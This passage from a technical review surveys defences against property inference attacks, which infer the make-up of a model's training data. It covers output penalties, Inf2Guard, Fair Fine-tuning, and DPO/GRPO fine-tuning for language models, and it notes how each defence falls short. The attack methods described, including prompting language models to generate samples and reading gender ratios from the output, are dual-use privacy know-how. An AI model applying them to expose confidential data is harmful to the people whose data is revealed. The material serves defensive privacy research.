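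These scores are easier to judge as errors. When all nine ratios are equally common, always answering 0.5 gives a typical error of 26 percentage points. An R² of 0.64 corresponds to an error of about 15 points, 0.32 to about 21, and 0.07 to about 25. The defence therefore made the other meta-classifiers considerably less accurate, but they still did better than always answering 0.5. This shows that the defence generalises in part, although Stock concludes without that qualification that it generalises. Partial generalisation is still an improvement on property unlearning.

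An attacker may also be able to recover information when R² is low. A meta-classifier might output 0.486 for models trained with a ratio of 0.1 and 0.514 for those trained with 0.9, with outputs for the other ratios evenly spaced in between. Its R² would be only 0.07, yet it would rank every model correctly. An attacker who knew how the defence had compressed the outputs could rescale them to recover the ratios. Real outputs are presumably much noisier, but R² alone does not show how noisy.

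An attacker could learn the new scale by training shadow models with the same defence and then training a meta-classifier on their outputs. As with property unlearning, nobody has reported trying this. Stock's extra meta-classifiers were all trained on undefended shadow models.

Stock proposes testing the defence against a newer black-box attack that doesn't use a trained meta-classifier. The attack compares the target model's output probabilities with those of shadow models for each of two candidate properties, and picks the candidate whose shadow models' outputs are closer to the target's overall. According to its inventors, five shadow models per candidate can be enough. An attacker who knew the defence could feasibly train that many models with the defence applied.

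No one examined the weights of the defended models either. Before the defence, a white-box meta-classifier predicted the age ratio in UTKFace from the weights with an R² of 0.86, compared with 0.63 from outputs alone. A network could satisfy a penalty on outputs by adjusting its last layer while its earlier layers still reflected the original ratio. The published results therefore support using this defence for a model that users can only query, but not for one whose weights the owner plans to release.

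### Retraining the meta-classifier

In Grari's version of the method, the adversary keeps learning during training, so the model cannot settle on outputs that work only against an outdated adversary. Stock and colleagues suggest doing the same for dataset properties by retraining the meta-classifier on the target model's changed outputs in every epoch (pass through the data).

Adapting Grari's adversary to a dataset property is difficult because it infers an attribute of each person, so one model provides many training examples. A meta-classifier infers a single ratio for the whole dataset. If it were retrained on only one target model, it would learn to give that model's true ratio whatever the outputs were.

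The owner would need to train many defended shadow models with different ratios alongside the target and update the meta-classifier on all of them. With the numbers above, that means training 1,800 networks at once. A smaller collection might be enough, but it could also weaken the meta-classifier that the target is trained to resist. The amount of computation required may explain why retraining remains a suggestion.

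### How Inf2Guard retrains its opponent

Inf2Guard avoids this computation by defining the property over a group of records given to the model. It trains an *encoder*, a network that turns each record into a list of numbers called a representation. Other people can build their own models on these representations. The attacker receives the representations of a group of records and tries to infer the share of women in that group. One encoder can process thousands of groups with different shares, which provides enough labelled examples to train the opponent.

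The objective comes from *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let *f* be the encoder, **X** a group of records with labels **y**, **R** = *f*(**X**) their representations, and *u* the share of women. Then

I(**R**; *u*) = H(*u*) − H(*u* | **R**),

where H(*u*) is the uncertainty about the share beforehand and H(*u* | **R**) is the uncertainty left after seeing the representations. If they reveal nothing about the share, the difference is zero. Noorbakhsh and colleagues set two goals for the encoder: make I(**R**; *u*) small and make I(**y**; **R**) large.

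Computing either quantity directly is usually infeasible, so two further networks stand in for them. A *property network* assigns a probability q_Ψ(*u* | **R**) to each possible share, where Ψ denotes its weights. Its average log-probability for the correct share can never exceed −H(*u* | **R**), and equals it only when the network's probabilities are exactly right. Training the property network as well as possible therefore estimates −H(*u* | **R**). Since H(*u*) depends only on how the trainer draws the groups, the first goal becomes

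min over *f* of max over Ψ of 𝔼[log q_Ψ(*u* | *f*(**X**))].

The property network tries to raise this number and the encoder tries to lower it. A *label network*, with weights Ω, does the same job for the labels, except that it and the encoder both want a high value. Together the goals give

max over *f* of { λ · min over Ψ of −𝔼[log q_Ψ(*u* | *f*(**X**))] + (1 − λ) · max over Ω of 𝔼[log q_Ω(**y** | *f*(**X**))] }.

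The first part is the property network's usual classification loss, and the second is the label network's loss with its sign reversed. Each round updates the property network to guess the share better, the label network to predict labels better, and the encoder to make the share harder to guess and the labels easier to predict. These losses are on a different scale from Stock's squared errors, so a λ of 0.75 here does not mean five times as much suppression as a λ of 0.15 in Stock's method.

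Noorbakhsh and colleagues start from a known upper bound on mutual information, but their final objective is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. If the property network is too weak to find the share, its score underestimates the leak, and the penalty doesn't push the encoder to remove the rest. They also note that training three networks against one another may not reach the theoretical equilibrium. Retraining the property network makes the penalty harder to evade, but the penalty still depends on how well that network can find the share.

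### Results on three datasets

The label tasks were predicting from census records whether someone earned over $50,000, judging from a hand X-ray (the RSNA dataset) whether a patient was older than 132 months, and detecting smiles in celebrity photographs (CelebA). The share of women had four possible values in the census groups, from 20% to 50%, seven in the X-ray groups, from 20% to 80%, and eleven in the photograph groups, from 0% to 100%. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the attacker's accuracy.

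| λ | Census | RSNA | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% / 68% | 83% / 52% | 91% / 50% |
| 0.25 | 80% / 61% | 82% / 25% | 91% / 28% |
| 0.5 | 78% / 52% | 82% / 24% | 91% / 17% |
| 0.75 | 76% / 34% | 80% / 19% | 89% / 11% |
| 1 | 45% / 26% | 50% / 15% | 53% / 10% |
| Random guess of the share | 25% | 14.3% | 9.1% |

At λ = 0.5, the attacker's accuracy on CelebA fell from 50% to 17%, with no visible loss of task accuracy. At λ = 0.75, the attacker was close to guessing on CelebA and not far above it on RSNA, while task accuracy dropped by two or three points. At λ = 1, the encoder is trained only to hide the share. Nothing in the objective then rewards keeping information useful for the task, and accuracy on these yes-or-no tasks falls to roughly 50%.

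Noorbakhsh and colleagues took an ordinary encoder and added random noise to its representations until the attacker did no better than against Inf2Guard at λ = 0.75. Task accuracy was 52% on Census, 57% on RSNA and 66% on CelebA, compared with 76%, 80% and 89% for Inf2Guard. Random noise degrades all the information in the representation, whereas a trained encoder can remove mainly what reveals the share. Random noise is a fairly weak baseline, however, and the comparison includes no other defence built for dataset properties.

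The attack was a stricter test than Stock's. After training, Noorbakhsh and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new attack network on its representations, so the attacker could adapt to the defence. But this network had the same design as the property network, learned from the same groups, and also saw only the average of each group's representations. Suppose the encoder gives men and women the same average but spreads the women's values more widely. The average would then reveal nothing about the share of women in a group, even though the spread would reveal it. In the one experiment where the attacker summarised groups differently from the property network, it took the largest value in each position instead of the average, and did worse. Nobody tested an attack network that could read the whole group.

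*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) studies another kind of encoder, one designed to stop outsiders from reconstructing its inputs. It reports a significant property leak in one of eight combinations of model and dataset. The paper cautions that the failed attacks do not prove that every population statistic is hidden. They show only that an attacker with that sample size and background knowledge found nothing reliable.

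A more basic limit is that *u* is the share of women in the records passing through the encoder, not in the data that trained it. The result is relevant to a hospital that sends encoded batches of patient records to a partner, but it does not show whether the encoder reveals the make-up of its own training set, which is the usual question in property inference. The attacker also never saw the encoder's weights.

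### Why hiding the share cost more on Census

At λ = 0.75, hiding the share lowered task accuracy on Census by nine points, and the attacker still did nine points better than chance. Noorbakhsh and colleagues do not explain why Census differed from the other datasets, but their experiments suggest three possible reasons.

The income label may be harder to separate from the share of women than the smile label is. Working hours and occupation help to predict income, and both differ on average between men and women, so an encoder that hides the share has to weaken some of this information. In a photograph, the shape of the mouth can indicate a smile while other parts of the face indicate sex, so the encoder can safely discard more. Noorbakhsh and colleagues also prove a trade-off theorem in which the minimum error depends on how strongly the label varies with the property.

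The Census groups also varied more in size, from 2 to about 32,000 records, while the other experiments used at most 100 X-rays or 20 celebrity photographs per group. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so it is 40 times smaller for 32,000 records than for 20. Information about sex that is too faint to reveal the share of each sex in a small group can therefore reveal it in a large one, so the Census encoder had to remove much more of that information. Repeating the Census experiment with groups of 20 would show how much of the drop in task performance comes from group size.

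Finally, the nine-point loss on Census may be partly chance. The experiment with the mismatched attacker used the same defence settings, and changing the attacker should not affect task accuracy. But accuracy on Census at λ = 0.75 was 81% in that experiment instead of 76%, a loss of four points from the same starting value. On the other two datasets, the two experiments differed by only one point. Census is probably the harder case, but a single run is not enough to tell by how much.

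### A penalty that reads the weights

Neither method does what the property-unlearning experiments called for, which was to hide a training-set property from the weights while the network is learning. Such a loss is easy to write down:

ℓ(θ) = (1 − λ) · L_task(θ) + λ · (*A*(θ) − *t*)²,

where *A* is a set-based meta-classifier that estimates the ratio from the weights θ, and *t* is the target ratio. Property unlearning already computes the necessary gradients, but nobody appears to have published a test of such a loss.

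A meta-classifier trained on finished shadow models may give meaningless estimates for a network that has just started learning, because the network's weights are still nearly random. The owner could train the meta-classifier on shadow models saved at several stages of training, or switch on the penalty late. Retraining the meta-classifier against the defence would again require a collection of defended models, and processing the weights takes more computation as networks grow.

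Recent work on property inference has taken other approaches. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) lists property unlearning and Inf2Guard among existing defences, and adjusts a model after training. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* proposes a defence for language models that does not change the training set.

The most similar methods protect something other than a dataset property. Researchers at North Carolina State University added a term to the training loss that pulls the weights of neurons in the same layer closer together. The term is meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a network's parameters, which requires telling the neurons apart. This shows that a loss can act directly on weights during training, but the distance between neurons is much simpler to measure than the share of women in a dataset.

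Another NC State project found that vulnerability to membership inference lies in a very small fraction of a network's weights, most of which also matter greatly for accuracy, so the researchers reset those weights to earlier values and fine-tuned them instead of removing the neurons. If the same is true of dataset properties, a penalty on the weights would have to change some of the weights the task depends on most, and the small drops in task performance measured for penalties on outputs would not reliably predict its effect.

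## Can fine-tuning change what a model's outputs reveal about its data?

Two methods from June 2026 fine-tune a finished model so that its outputs reveal less about the training set. Fair Fine-tuning works on classifiers and takes its property penalty from fairness research. The other method works on language models and changes the mix of text they generate. Neither needs a meta-classifier during fine-tuning, so the owner doesn't have to train hundreds of shadow models first. Both defend only the outputs, so an owner who publishes the weights can't rely on them.

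### A penalty borrowed from fairness

Suri and Evans introduced the simplest attack on a classifier, the Loss Test, which needs no shadow models. The attacker collects labelled records from two candidate populations, say men and women, measures the model's accuracy on each, and guesses that the owner trained on the population where accuracy is higher. Fair Fine-tuning is designed to close this accuracy gap.

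It does so through *equalized odds*, a common definition of fairness between groups. A classifier satisfies it if, among people with the same true label, it makes positive predictions equally often for each group. An income model would have to recognise the same share of high earners among men as among women, and mistake the same share of low earners for high ones. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) uses a relaxed version in which these error rates may differ by up to a set amount. If Y is the true label, Ŷ the prediction and A the group, the model's largest departure from equalized odds is

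Δ_EO = max over y of | Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1] − Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0] |.

*On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (2022) had already linked fairness to privacy for single attributes. It showed that training for group fairness also makes it harder to infer a person's sensitive attribute from a model's outputs, at some cost in task performance. Fair Fine-tuning extends the idea to the composition of the training set. An owner whose data contain only men would proceed as follows:

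1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out records of men and of women. If the two differ by no more than 10 percentage points, leave the model alone.
2. Collect labelled records of women, and mix in some of the original men's records, one for every five women. This replayed data keeps the model from forgetting what it learned about men.
3. Continue training from the existing weights with the loss L_CE + λ · Δ_EO, where L_CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and the suppression weight λ is 1.
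4. Measure the accuracy gap again.

### The bound

The method comes with a theorem, which limits how differently the model can behave on the two candidate populations. Take people with true label y. Suppose the model makes positive predictions for a share p of the men and a share q of the women among them. If women make up a share s of these people in one population and t in the other, the model's rates of positive predictions are

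(1 − s)p + sq and (1 − t)p + tq.

Subtracting the first from the second leaves (t − s)(q − p). The factor q − p is the model's unfairness for label y, and its size is at most Δ_EO. Averaging over the labels gives

gap ≤ Δ_EO · W, where W = Σ_y Pr[Y = y] · | t_y − s_y |.

W measures how much the two populations differ in composition. It is 0 if they have the same share of women at each label, and 1 if one contains only men and the other only women.

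Suppose an income model makes positive predictions for 80% of men and 70% of women among high earners, and for 10% of men and 15% of women among low earners. Δ_EO is the larger gap between men and women, 0.10. If women make up 20% of one population and 60% of the other at both income levels, W is 0.4 and the bound is 0.04. From the first population to the second, the positive prediction rate falls from 78% to 74% among high earners and rises from 11% to 13% among low earners. If each population has equally many high and low earners, the overall rates are 44.5% and 43.5%, a gap of one percentage point.

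In the theorem, the attacker's advantage is this gap, which differs from the advantage Suri and Evans defined. In their game, the attacker must distinguish models trained on one population from models trained on the other, whereas the theorem compares a single model's behaviour on two test populations. For example, every model trained on men might predict a high income for 30% of people in each group, and every model trained on women for 20%, with all of them satisfying equalized odds exactly. The bound would be zero for each model, yet an attacker could identify the training set by counting positive predictions.

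The averaging step also assumes that both populations have the same share of positive labels. Suppose the model correctly classifies 80% of high earners and misclassifies 10% of low earners in both groups, so that Δ_EO is zero. If 40% of men and 25% of women are high earners, the model predicts that 38% of men and 27.5% of women are, a gap of 10.5 percentage points when the bound is zero.

The experiments measure gaps in accuracy, and the theorem doesn't cover those. Even under perfect equalized odds, accuracy differs between the groups by

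Δπ · (TPR + FPR − 1),

where Δπ is the difference in their shares of positive labels, TPR is the share of true positives the model recognises, and FPR is the share of true negatives it gets wrong. In the example this comes to only 1.5 points. The paper that introduced the method acknowledges this floor under the accuracy gap, and treats it as small in most of its settings.

### Results on training sets with one group missing

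In all six main experiments, a model was trained on one group only and then fine-tuned on data from the other, which makes W equal to 1. The experiments cover income in the American Community Survey (ACS), reoffending by criminal defendants (COMPAS), creditworthiness (German Credit), age group from photographs (UTKFace) and occupation from short biographies (Bias in Bios). Each figure is an average over ten runs. The last column gives accuracy on the group the model was first trained on.

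| Data and original group | Accuracy gap | Δ_EO | Runs with a gap below 10 points | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, men | 14.3% → 2.5% | 78.0% → 4.3% | 10 | 79.6% → 75.7% |
| ACS, White people | 15.3% → 3.7% | 78.6% → 5.5% | 10 | 79.7% → 71.1% |
| COMPAS, African-Americans | 2.0% → 3.4% | 37.5% → 15.4% | 10 | 68.2% → 63.8% |
| German Credit, men | 14.0% → 6.0% | 28.8% → 17.3% | 8 | 70.3% → 69.7% |
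| UTKFace, White people | 7.1% → 5.5% | 17.7% → 15.5% | 10 | not given |
| Bias in Bios, men | 5.2% → 0.9% | 9.1% → 8.3% | 10 | not given |

On COMPAS, the gap widened slightly and accuracy fell by more than four points. An owner following the procedure would not have applied the defence to that model, because its gap was already far below 10 points. The same is true of the photograph and biography models, so the owner would have used the defence in only three of the six settings.

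Most of the improvement on ACS came from the added data. With λ set to 0, which removes the fairness penalty but keeps the women's records and the replayed men's records, the accuracy gap between men and women was 4.2 points. The penalty lowered it further to 2.5. The penalty had a larger effect on fairness itself, lowering Δ_EO from 20.6% to 4.3%. Raising λ to 5 reduced Δ_EO to only 1.3% but widened the accuracy gap to 10.8 points, which exceeds the supposed bound.

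Replay was essential. When the fine-tuning data contained only women, the model lost so much of what it had learned about men that the gap rose to 23.0 points, higher than with no defence. Replaying one record for every twenty new ones was enough to reduce the gap to 3.4 points.

The added data also change the property to be hidden. A model trained on records of men and then on records of women no longer has an all-male training set, so an attacker who concludes that it learned from both groups is correct. In this respect Fair Fine-tuning resembles retraining on a more balanced dataset, and both require the owner to find labelled records of the missing group.

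Another experiment varied the share of men in the original data. With 90% men, the accuracy gap was 1.6 points or less before any defence, and it reached 13.9 points only when the data contained no women. This is probably because the standard ACS features include sex. In all-male data that column never varies, so the network doesn't learn how to treat the other value, and adding a few women is enough to correct this. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about realistic ratios, where the Loss Test finds almost nothing even without a defence.

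Stronger attackers might find more. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the black-box attack that Stock proposed trying on the 2024 loss. In most settings, it beat the best white-box attack known at the time. Nobody has tried this attack, or one that reads the weights, on a model after Fair Fine-tuning. The Fair Fine-tuning paper argues that weight-reading attacks should weaken too, because equalized odds removes the differences between groups that they exploit, but this is a guess based only on the model's outputs.

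The 10-point threshold makes the defence look safer than it is. The paper treats any smaller gap as undetectable and attributes the threshold to Suri and Evans, but their attacker learns a threshold from locally trained models instead of using a fixed one. Their Loss Test has no threshold and is based only on which accuracy is higher. If an attacker has 10,000 labelled records from each group and the model is about 75% accurate, chance produces differences of around 0.6 points, so a real gap of 2.5 points would stand out clearly. The results give only the size of the gap, so it is unknown whether the gap would point to the right group.

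### The failure on law-school data

The method did worst on LSAC, a dataset of 20,800 law students used to predict who passed the bar exam. For a model trained on men, the accuracy gap fell from 74.3 to 8.8 points, and six of ten runs ended below the 10-point threshold. For a model trained on White students, the gap fell from 49.8 to 25.2 points, and no run came close to the threshold. These runs used no replayed data because replay would have preserved the near-perfect accuracy on the original group and kept the gap wide.

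The paper attributes this to two features of the data. There were 17,493 White students and only 3,307 others, too few to correct the model. About 85% of the White students passed, against 52% of the others, which raises the minimum accuracy gap between the groups. Even a perfectly fair model that correctly identified 95% of the students who passed but only half of those who failed would have an accuracy gap of 0.33 × 0.45, or about 15 points.

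The original models were about 99.9% accurate, but test scores, grades and family income are unlikely to predict bar exam results that well. One of the inputs may have revealed the exam result. The failure did occur in this experiment, but it may not be typical of data with unequal groups.

### What it cost

In the four settings with published figures, accuracy on the original group fell by 0.6 to 8.6 points. The largest loss was on ACS when the missing group was defined by race. These are much larger losses than the fraction of a point that Stock and colleagues reported for their penalty on the inferred ratio.

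Fine-tuning probably made the model more accurate on the other group. If the ACS model trained on men was 14.3 points less accurate on women, it was correct for about 65% of women before fine-tuning. Afterwards the two accuracies were 2.5 points apart on average, so accuracy on women was at least 73%. An owner who serves both groups may get a better model overall, while one who serves only the original group sees only the loss in accuracy. By comparison, differentially private training lowered accuracy on the same task by about one point and left the gap at 13 to 14 points.

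### Reading a language model's data from its text

An attacker can use a language model, unlike a classifier, to generate new examples that resemble its training data. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models of about seven or eight billion parameters on ChatDoctor, a collection of patient-doctor conversations. The share of female patients in the fine-tuning data was 30%, 50% or 70%.

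The generation attack requires only the ability to prompt the model. The attacker gives the model an opening line, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question.", and lets it continue. After collecting 2,000 continuations for each of three prompts, the attacker uses another language model to label the patient in each continuation as female, male or unclear, then calculates the share of women among the clear cases.

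How accurately an attack can estimate a property of the fine-tuning data from a model's outputs depends on the training loss. In *chat-completion* mode, the loss covers every word of the conversation, so the model learns to write like the patients as well as the doctors. The attack's average error on Llama-3 was then about one percentage point. In *question-answering* mode, the loss covers only the doctor's reply, and the average error on Llama-1 was almost 18 points. When the true share of women was 30%, the share in that model's output was about 66%. It had been 64% before fine-tuning, so the attack's estimate mostly reflected the earlier training.

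Huang and colleagues' other attack uses shadow models. The attacker fine-tunes five or six of them at each of seven ratios, generates roughly 100,000 texts per prompt from each, and records how often various words appear. A meta-classifier then learns to estimate the ratio from the most informative words. In chat-completion mode, these are obvious ones such as "his", "her" and "female". In question-answering mode, they are less obvious, and for Llama-3 they included "cigarette" and "quit", which appeared more often when the training data had fewer women.

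In question-answering mode, the word-frequency attack had an average error of between 8 and 9 percentage points on the two Llama models. Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 13.3 points, so the attack recovered some information, but not much. On a third model, Pythia, it did no better than always guessing 50%. The attack also depended on knowing the target's base model. When the attacker built shadow models from Llama-3 but the target was Llama-1, the errors at true shares of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 points to about 20, the same as guessing 50%.

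### Temperature and subsampling

Huang and colleagues considered two simple defences. One changes the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how often it picks unlikely words. This altered the estimates without hiding the order of the datasets:

| True share of women | Estimate at temperature 0.5 | At 1 (normal) | At 1.5 | At 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20.0% | 35.5% | 41.5% | 45.9% |
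| 50% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| 70% | 86.9% | 69.6% | 64.5% | 68.7% |

At every temperature, a higher true share still produced a higher estimate, so an attacker who knew the temperature could correct for it. At 0.5, the differences between datasets were larger than normal. The defence also fails if users can set the temperature.

The other defence, *subsampling*, discards records and retrains the model, as already described for the census data, here with a publicly known ratio as the target. The number of records discarded depends on the original share. In a dataset of 3,000 records, raising a property's share from 3% to 5% means discarding 1,200 records without the property, while lowering it from 7% to 5% means discarding about 63 records with it.

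### Steering the outputs towards a chosen ratio

*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, by the same four researchers, proposes a replacement for these defences. The model's owner picks a target ratio, much as in the 2024 loss on the inferred ratio, and fine-tunes the model until the generation attack returns that target. The paper adapts two techniques that developers normally use to make language models helpful and harmless.

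*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. If π is the model during training, π_ref the original model, y⁺ the preferred text and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss for a prompt x is

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely, relative to the original model, and β sets how sharply it responds. To hide a ratio, the owner builds the pairs in this way:

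1. Generate texts from the fine-tuned model with the attack prompts, and label each as having the property or not. Drop the unclear ones.
2. Compare the share with the property to the target.
3. If the share is too low, prefer texts with the property and reject those without it. If it is too high, do the reverse.

A model trained on data in which 70% of patients are women would learn from pairs that always prefer an imagined male patient to an imagined female one. Between 50 and 500 pairs were enough. Because this preference is fixed at the start, the owner saves several versions of the model during training and keeps the one closest to the target.

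*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) generates new texts throughout training, which lets the direction change. At each step it draws a group of texts from the current model and measures the share r with the property. With target r_t and tolerance ε, the rewards are:

- if r < r_t − ε, 1 for texts with the property and 0 for the rest;
- if r > r_t + ε, 0 for texts with the property and 1 for the rest;
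- otherwise 0 for all, and training stops.

The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each text's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a group of ten texts has seven about women and three about men, and the target is 50%. Each text about a man gets a reward of 1 and each text about a woman gets 0, so the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. The resulting scores are about +1.5 for texts about men and −0.65 for texts about women, so the update makes texts about men more likely and texts about women less likely. Another term can penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour. This term stands in for the task loss, because the rest of the objective doesn't measure how well the model answers medical questions.

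### How far the defences hindered each attack

The experiments used two datasets. For ChatDoctor, the model was Llama-1, the property was again the share of women, and the target was 50%. For MedCalc, a set of medical calculation problems, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5, and the property was the share of problems using a particular formula for kidney function. That share was 3%, 5% or 7%, and the target was 5%. The attack columns give the average error in percentage points, so higher numbers mean better protection. "Constant guess" is the error from always answering with the target.

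**MedCalc**

| Defence | Generation, chat | Word frequency, chat | Accuracy, chat | Generation, Q&A | Word frequency, Q&A | Accuracy, Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.92 | 37.4% | 20.75 | 0.85 | 37.0% |
| Subsampling | 1.53 | 1.59 | 34.9% | 20.65 | 2.19 | 33.9% |
| Temperature | 2.64 | 1.05 | 30.9% | 6.53 | 1.46 | 31.7% |
| DPO | 1.55 | 1.39 | 36.8% | 4.70 | 1.78 | 38.4% |
| GRPO | 1.17 | 1.33 | 37.0% | 2.01 | 1.37 | 37.7% |
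| Constant guess | 1.33 | 1.33 | – | 1.33 | 1.33 | – |

**ChatDoctor**

| Defence | Generation, chat | Word frequency, chat | F1, chat | Generation, Q&A | Word frequency, Q&A | F1, Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 | 18.1 | 10.0 | 0.834 |
| Subsampling | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 0.838 |
| Temperature | 9.2 | 28.9 | 0.802 | 13.0 | 17.8 | 0.803 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 | 14.8 | 13.9 | 0.833 |
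| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 | 15.0 | 28.8 | 0.834 |
| Constant guess | 13.3 | 13.3 | – | 13.3 | 13.3 | – |

ChatDoctor in chat-completion mode is the most informative case because the undefended model leaked the most there. Both DPO and GRPO raised the generation attack's error above that of a constant guess, but the word-frequency attack kept much of its accuracy, with errors of 7 to 8 points. Only subsampling brought both attacks to the level of a constant guess without a large error in either direction.

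On MedCalc, the attacks revealed much less even without a defence. Both were only a few tenths of a point better than always answering 5%, and DPO and GRPO removed most or all of that advantage. In question-answering mode, the generation attack already failed without a defence, with an error of 20.75 points. The defences made its answers more accurate only because they moved the outputs towards 5%, which was near the true value.

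A defence can make an attack more accurate if its target is close to the true share. In a test with two diagnoses at once, the owner set both targets to 5%. Digestive disorders made up 12.7% of the data, and the defences moved the attack's estimates away from that figure. But mental disorders made up 5.1%, and there the attack's error fell from 2.9 points to 0.6 with DPO.

Task performance fell little on MedCalc, where changes are easy to see because fine-tuning had raised accuracy from 17% to 37%. DPO and GRPO kept nearly all of that gain. Temperature scaling lowered accuracy by six points in chat-completion mode. Subsampling lowered it by two and a half, which is within the variation between individual models.

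The ChatDoctor scores can't support a similar conclusion. The F1 score measures how closely the model's answers resemble a physician's, and Llama-1 scored 0.846 before any fine-tuning on ChatDoctor. A defence that erased everything the model learned from the dataset might therefore leave the score unchanged.

Fine-tuning a model on a subsampled dataset took up to three hours on two graphics processors. GRPO usually took more computation, running for two to five hours on four processors, while DPO took under half an hour on two. The main advantage of GRPO and DPO is that the owner doesn't need the original training data.

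### Traces that remain

Despite the attack's high error on ChatDoctor after DPO, the models' outputs may still reveal information about the true ratio. The share of women in the generated texts was 4.3 points away from 50% on average. If those deviations were random, the attack's error should have stayed near the 13.3 points of a constant guess. It was 17.4, almost the highest value possible with deviations of that size, so nearly all of them were away from the true ratio. Models trained on 30% women apparently generated slightly more than half women, and those trained on 70% slightly less. An attacker who knew about this overshoot could reverse the estimate to tell whether women made up more or less than half of the training data. The GRPO figures show no such pattern, probably because its rewards change direction when the share passes the target.

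The same reversal appears in individual words. The researchers tested four prompts not used in training and measured the correlation between each word's frequency and the true share of women. A correlation of 1 or −1 would let an attacker rank the datasets perfectly.

| Word | No defence | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| his | −0.93 | −0.66 | +0.54 |
| he | −0.91 | −0.64 | +0.45 |
| himself | −0.92 | −0.71 | −0.31 |
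| her | +0.92 | +0.92 | +0.90 |
| female | +0.80 | +0.15 | −0.45 |

With DPO, "his" became more common in the outputs of models with more women in their training data. The correlation for "her" hardly changed under either defence, remaining at about 0.90 or above. Neither method targets particular words, and a patient's story can mention a wife, a mother or a daughter whatever the patient's sex. As with the earlier defences, the published tests used only undefended shadow models, so they don't show how well an attacker could exploit the remaining correlations.

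The unfamiliar prompts also weakened the defence against the generation attack. The attack's average error was 11.7 points with DPO and 7.6 with GRPO, compared with 4.2 with no defence. GRPO did worst on a prompt asking the model to imagine someone explaining their health concerns, where the error was only 4.6 points. An attacker needs only one such prompt that the owner left out of training, even if the owner trained on many others.

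Other attacks on fine-tuned language models could use information that neither defence controls. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) infers how much of a model's data came from Delaware court cases and how much from Arizona cases. It compares the model's outputs with reference collections that mix the two in different proportions and picks the most similar. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) predicts the subject area of the training data about as well from outputs as from internal activations.

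A model's weights can also reveal information about its training data. Both groups of ChatDoctor experiments used *LoRA*, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. Developers often share these sets publicly. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) trained networks to predict from such weights which data sources a language model had learned from. *W2T* (2026) used a linear classifier on a representation of the weights to predict attributes of the training data, such as the facial features in a set of photographs. No one has applied either method to a model defended with DPO or GRPO.

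### Hiding a bias that ought to be visible

The researchers warn that their defence could also conceal facts that should be public, such as demographic bias in the training data. They judge that the benefit to confidentiality is greater than this risk, but give no evidence for the comparison.

A hospital considering a medical chatbot might prompt it for sample patients to check whether the developer trained it mostly on data from men. After DPO or GRPO, about half the samples would be women. But this fine-tuning changes only which patients the model generates, and adds no knowledge about treating real ones. If the training data included too few women for the model to recognise their symptoms, it would still give women worse advice, and the hospital's check would no longer reveal the problem.

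Fair Fine-tuning carries less of this risk because it closes the gap partly by teaching the model about the missing group. But its paper warns that a company could apply just enough of the penalty to pass a test for one attribute while the model still discriminated by another that nobody had measured. An auditor would do better to test a model's accuracy separately for each group than to infer fairness from the apparent make-up of its data.

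## How is an attribute removed from a network's internal representations?

A bank may not mind outsiders knowing that 40% of its loan applicants are women, but may not want its network to infer each applicant's sex. It then has to remove sex from the network's representation of each applicant, meaning the activations that later layers use to reach a decision. Balancing the dataset doesn't achieve this, because a network trained on equal numbers of men and women can still encode each person's sex. But the bank can use every record as a labelled example to train a probe that detects sex in the representations, so it needs no shadow models and can retrain the probe as often as necessary.

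### Reversing the probe's gradient

One approach is adversarial training. It resembles Inf2Guard, but its adversary is a probe that predicts one person's attribute instead of a group's ratio. The adversary and the task classifier both receive the encoder's representation **h**. Training updates the adversary's weights to lower the adversary's loss and the encoder's weights to raise it.

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, do both in one backward pass by placing a *gradient reversal layer* between encoder and adversary. They wanted features that look the same for two kinds of data, so that a classifier trained on one would work on the other. The layer has no weights, and two rules define it:

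forward: R(**h**) = **h**;  backward: dR/d**h** = −λ**I**.

A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and an adversary that predicts the attribute. It leaves activations unchanged on the forward pass but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. No real function has both properties, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova et al., 2015) calls the layer a "pseudo-function". The encoder in effect minimises L_task − λ · L_adversary.

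Suppose raising one activation slightly would lower the task loss at a rate of 0.3 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.5, because the activation helps predict both the label and the attribute. With λ = 1, the encoder's gradient is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so training lowers the activation, which loses some task information but helps hide the attribute. With λ = 0.5, the gradient is −0.3 + 0.25 = −0.05, so training raises the activation.

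### A new classifier recovers the attribute

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an attribute is gone once the adversary fails to predict it. Their encoders processed tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The attributes were the author's race (inferred from dialect), gender and age. Every dataset was balanced, so guessing gave 50% accuracy.

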